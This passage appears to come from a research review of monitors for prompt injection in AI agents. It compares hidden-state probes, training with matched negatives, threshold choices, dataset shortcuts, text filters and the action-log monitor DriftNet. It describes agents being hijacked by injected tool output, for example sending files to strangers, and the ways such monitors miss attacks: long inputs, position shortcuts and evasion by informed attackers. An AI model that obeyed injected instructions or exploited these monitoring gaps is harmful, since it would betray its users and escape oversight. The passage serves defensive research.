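| Harmless look-alike | Ignore | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instruction | Ignore | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Plain-text attack | Flag | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

In seen applications, the standard probes ranked the real attack above its clean twin with a median AUROC of 0.87. But they also responded so strongly to the point in the conversation that most clean twins scored above the threshold.

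### Training with matched negatives

Kale and Vishwanath trained the improved probes with matched negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble the attacks in everything except the injected request. For each attack with one particular kind of formatting, they added its clean twin and a harmless look-alike to the training data. They also added the other points in clean runs, so that position no longer predicted the label, and plain-text attacks, so that formatting no longer predicted it.

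This raised the median AUROC against the clean twin to 0.98 in seen applications. The old and new probes both scored nearly 1.00 on the standard test, so it didn't show the difference between them. Kale and Vishwanath had also switched to a more strongly regularised classifier, but with the old training data it still flagged 59 percent of twins and 95 percent of look-alikes. Most of the reduction in false alarms therefore came from the new training data.

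The added examples have to match closely, because each kind mainly removes one shortcut. Adding clean twins lowered false alarms on twins from 57 to 22 percent, but adding the same number of clean moments from other positions lowered them only to 45 percent. Adding twins did little to reduce false alarms on look-alikes, 89 percent of which still triggered an alarm. Adding look-alikes cut that to 12 percent.

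The remedy also only partly works on other formats. Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two attack formats for which the training data contained no look-alikes. In applications seen in training, the improved probes still flagged 49 percent of these notices, compared with 92 percent for the same classifier trained on standard data. A developer would have to anticipate which formats harmless messages and attacks might share.

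### New applications and stricter thresholds

A company may want to use one probe for many products, including ones that didn't exist when it trained the probe. In new applications, the improved probes still raised few false alarms but missed 42 percent of plain-text attacks at the default threshold. How well they caught the original, formatted attacks depended on the model. The next table shows the percentage of attacks each probe catches when its threshold is set to flag 5 percent of clean twins.

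| Model | Standard probe | Matched negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 78 | 96 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30 | 82 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91 | 91 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 62 | 58 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 59 | 54 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23 | 31 |

An operator can't set a threshold this way without clean twins of real traffic. A more practical method is to choose the threshold that flags 1 percent of normal tool outputs in the training applications. In applications seen in training, the improved probes caught a median 95 percent of the attacks that the agent had obeyed, and the standard probes caught 79 percent. Both types of probe sent about 20,000 of every million outputs to the second check. But the new classifier already caught 91 percent with the standard data, so most of the gain came from the classifier rather than the matched negatives. The improvement over the standard probe was statistically clear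 in only three of the six models.

In new applications, the same method gave 82 percent for the improved probes and 80 percent for the standard ones. When Kale and Vishwanath instead set the threshold on the new application's own normal traffic, the standard probes did better, with 87 percent compared with 74 percent for the improved ones. That threshold is strict enough to lie above the scores of most clean twins, so it hides much of the position shortcut. At the default threshold, the shortcut sends many more outputs to the second check. In seen applications, the standard probes sent 315,000 outputs per million, and the improved ones sent 74,000.

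In the comparison with clean twins, the middle layer worked best on new applications for Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B, whereas all three had peaked at 83 percent of the depth or later in Dong and colleagues' test. Qwen3.5-9B still did best at early layers, and using its middle layer instead lowered AUROC by 0.08. Some of the late peaks may therefore have come from the test, though the two studies also used different training data. The middle layer seems a reasonable first choice, but it still needs checking.

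All these results come from AgentDojo, which reuses one attacker account per application. In applications seen in training, the probes may partly rely on recognising that account. They can't do this in new applications, where the improved probes still ranked attacks above their twins with a median AUROC of 0.92.

### Scrambled banners and unfamiliar datasets

Images can create the same kind of shortcut. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for text and images, to detect malicious banners on website screenshots. It separated them from clean screenshots with an AUROC of 0.998. When the researchers replaced the malicious text with gibberish but kept the banner's position, colour, font and length, the probe still separated the banners from clean screenshots with an AUROC of 0.998. When it had to rank malicious banners above gibberish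 ones, it scored 0.489, about the same as guessing.

The probe did react to text, since it ranked malicious banners above plain coloured rectangles with an AUROC of 0.990. It also ranked them above banners with harmless commands, with an AUROC of 0.718, so it may have picked up some of their meaning. The evidence is limited to one model and 20 injected steps in the test set. The scrambled banners also kept the punctuation and capital letters typical of the attacks, and the probe might have responded to those.

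For injections in text, Li and colleagues found that four numbers about each step gave an AUROC of 1.000, compared with the probe's 0.705 and 0.771. One of the four was the difference in length between the step and its clean version, which is zero for every clean example by definition and positive for every attack. The perfect score therefore results from a flaw in the test and doesn't show that the detector is usable.

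Larger collections of attacks give probes another shortcut, because they combine datasets that each have their own style. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary prompts. Most contained only malicious or only harmless examples, so a probe could classify an example correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) also tests probes on datasets they haven't seen, and nine of its 13 benchmarks have the same problem.

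Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation, which holds out random examples, with a test that holds out an entire dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Some of the drop may reflect new kinds of attack rather than shortcuts. None of seven standard remedies closed the gap. Removing 14 internal features that seemed specific to particular datasets barely changed the score, and Fomin doesn't claim they cause the gap.

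On held-out datasets, the Llama probe caught 67 percent of indirect injections and flagged 6.8 percent of harmless prompts at the default threshold. If 1 percent of tool outputs contained such attacks, only about one alarm in eleven would be real.

### What the monitor needs from the model

A probe needs the model's hidden states. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* considers this access realistic for operators of open-weight models, but customers who use a closed model through an API don't have it. The company that runs the closed model does, as the probes at Anthropic and Google show. Fomin suggests that customers could run a smaller open model alongside the closed one and probe that instead. Such a probe could detect an injection, but it would not directly show how the agent itself processes it.

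Each model also needs its own probe, layer and threshold, because the best layer varies widely between models. The same method can work on one model and fail on another. Fomin's probes caught 98.9 percent of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool output, on Llama-3.1-8B but none on Qwen-3.5-2B. Replacing the agent's model therefore means training and testing the monitor again.

Monitors also miss more attacks when inputs are long. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in prompts made very long by adding whole code repositories. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14 percent of attacks in short prompts and 99 percent in long ones. A probe that learns which tokens to weight most missed 10 percent and 88 percent. In both designs, hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can outweigh a few suspicious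 ones.

Kramár and colleagues solved much of this problem by scoring windows of ten tokens and using the highest score. Their probe missed 3.0 percent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of long harmless prompts. Another design, which relied on the highest-scoring single tokens, missed no long attacks but flagged 82 percent of long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

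Better averaging doesn't help if the direction changes meaning during a conversation, as Lampinen and colleagues found for true and false answers. Attackers who know about a probe can also try to evade it, so detection rates on fixed sets of attacks may overstate the protection it provides.

### Monitors that don't read hidden states

A text-only filter avoids most of these requirements. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple one that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output. With matched negatives, it flagged 8 percent of clean twins and 4 percent of look-alikes in applications seen in training. With the threshold from the training applications, it caught a median of 100 percent of the attacks that the agents had obeyed, compared with 95 percent for the probes.

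With that threshold, the text filter caught only 38 percent of these attacks in new applications, while the probes caught 82 percent. With a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, the filter caught 87 percent and the probes 74. The probes' main advantage here is therefore that their thresholds transfer better, not that hidden states always reveal more than the words do. Probes also caught more plain-text attacks. AgentDojo repeats a few attack formats, which probably favours a filter that counts words.

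Fomin compared the Llama probe with PromptGuard 2, a more capable text classifier from Meta. PromptGuard caught only 37 percent of indirect injections but flagged 0.4 percent of harmless prompts. If 1 percent of tool outputs contained attacks, about half of PromptGuard's alarms would be real, a much higher share than for the probe at its default threshold.

Another approach is to watch what the agent does. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small model on logs of tool calls, including the agent's stated reasoning and the tool outputs. The model also receives the user's contacts, because sending a file to a colleague may be routine while sending it to a stranger may be theft. It predicts whether an injection took over the run and labels each step as benign, an injection's entry point, hijacked, or containing an injection that the agent resisted.

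Unlike exposure probes, DriftNet distinguishes injections that succeed from those that are merely present. On test runs with new kinds of task, it reached an F1 of 0.983, flagged none of 218 resisted attacks and flagged 2.9 percent of harmless runs designed to look suspicious. It found the exact entry point in 98.7 percent of successful attacks, so an operator knows which source to distrust and which actions to undo.

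These runs are synthetic and come from a single generator. A simple lookup of the people and organisations in them identifies compromised runs with 86 percent accuracy, so DriftNet may also benefit from a shortcut. Pinjari and Saint-Germain note that DriftNet can't block actions because it reads them after the agent has taken them. Anthropic's action classifier checks each action before it executes, but that requires a language model to evaluate every one.
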